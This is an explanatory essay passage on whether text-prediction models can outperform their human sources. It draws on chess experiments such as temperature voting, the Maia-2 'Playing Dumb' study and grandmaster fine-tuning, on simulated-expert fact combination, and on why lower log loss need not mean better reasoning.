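A short proof shows why the temperature matters. Suppose every player is equally likely to have produced the move in any given position. The exact predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the exact predictor never beats the best player if moves are sampled from its unaltered probabilities.

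Low temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest are divided equally among six mistakes. Ordinary sampling gives the best move 40% of the time, while always choosing the most likely move gives it every time. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the vote always selects it, so the method works only when players make different errors. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the dataset with the 1500 limit, which may explain why the model trained on it did not surpass its players.

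In a sample of games, low temperature raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A 1500 rating is also ordinary for a club player.

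### Combining what different people know

The proof assumes that a text's subject is independent of who writes it. In practice, lawyers write more about law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if people write more about what they know, a predictor can surpass every individual source without any change of temperature.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test divided equally between the fields, either person scores 60%. The exact predictor does Bayesian averaging over the two writers, using the subject of the text as evidence about who wrote it, so it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, in each field. It is much better than either person overall, but slightly worse than each of them in their own field.

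Abreu and colleagues tested three ways a model could surpass its sources, using paragraphs of invented facts from simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model that always gave its likeliest answer was right over 80% of the time. When experts mostly wrote about their own subjects, a model with enough experts to learn from could approach perfect accuracy, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

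The hardest test required combining facts that no single expert knew together. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew where that author was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Writing out the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60%. This is a gain over any single expert, but the answers follow from facts in the training data. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

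Predictors can also fall far short of their sources. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer, trained only by prediction, that plays at a rating of about 1837. Its developers further trained versions of it on the games of individual players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. The starting model was rated 1886; the So version reached 1910, barely outside the margin of error, and the Nakamura version became weaker. A few thousand games by a grandmaster were evidently not enough to teach the model how that player finds good moves.

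### The actress and the weak player

A newer chess experiment tests a case close to Yudkowsky's actress. The network Maia-2 predicts the moves, including mistakes, that human players of a stated rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, whichever rating the network had been given.

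The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which converts those numbers into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves in new positions of this kind rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the information needed for the better move was therefore present when the network predicted the blunder. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that the related Maia-3 uses its deeper layers more at higher ratings. The two results are compatible because a network can represent a threat at every rating but use that information differently depending on the rating.

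This supports Yudkowsky's point that a predictor of errors need not be as limited as the people who make them, but it doesn't show ability beyond human players. Maia-2 also trained on strong players' games, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions where it already found the best move when set to its highest rating.

### Why lower loss need not mean better reasoning

Log loss counts every token, but reasoning often depends on a few. Consider a 1,000-token solution to a problem in which the only difficult step is a choice among eight methods. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all eight has a loss of 3 bits on that choice. Another predictor assigns all its probability to the correct method but is worse at predicting style, which adds 0.01 bits of loss per token, or 10 bits in total. The first predictor has the lower loss, but it would choose the right method only one time in eight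 when generating its own solution.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that models that predict text better than people in the human experiments may still plan poorly, and that their advantage may partly reflect broader general knowledge.

Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better results in later training. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained a model on records of other models carrying out tasks on a computer. The loss was 0.063 on records from Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.183 on those from DeepSeek-V3.2, yet the DeepSeek records led to the best task performance. This evidence is limited because the losses come from different texts, and the DeepSeek records may contain more entropy or more that was new to the model. The experiment also concerns later training, so a lower loss on the same broad collection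 of text could still go with better reasoning on average.

Reinforcement learning also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it rewards a model for the outcome of its answer, such as a correct proof, whether or not a person would have written it. A model can therefore learn methods that appear nowhere in human text, and its log loss on human text may rise. If such a model solves a problem that no person has solved, this doesn't show that predicting human text would have been enough. Pretraining may still have contributed a lot, since reinforcement learning may build on knowledge that the model already had.

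One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought the question had become academic by 2024 because developers were already using so much synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That may be right for forecasting what AI systems will do, but the question still matters for the comparison with Solomonoff induction, because the theorems behind that comparison concern log loss. Testing whether human text alone can produce superhuman ability requires models trained on nothing else.
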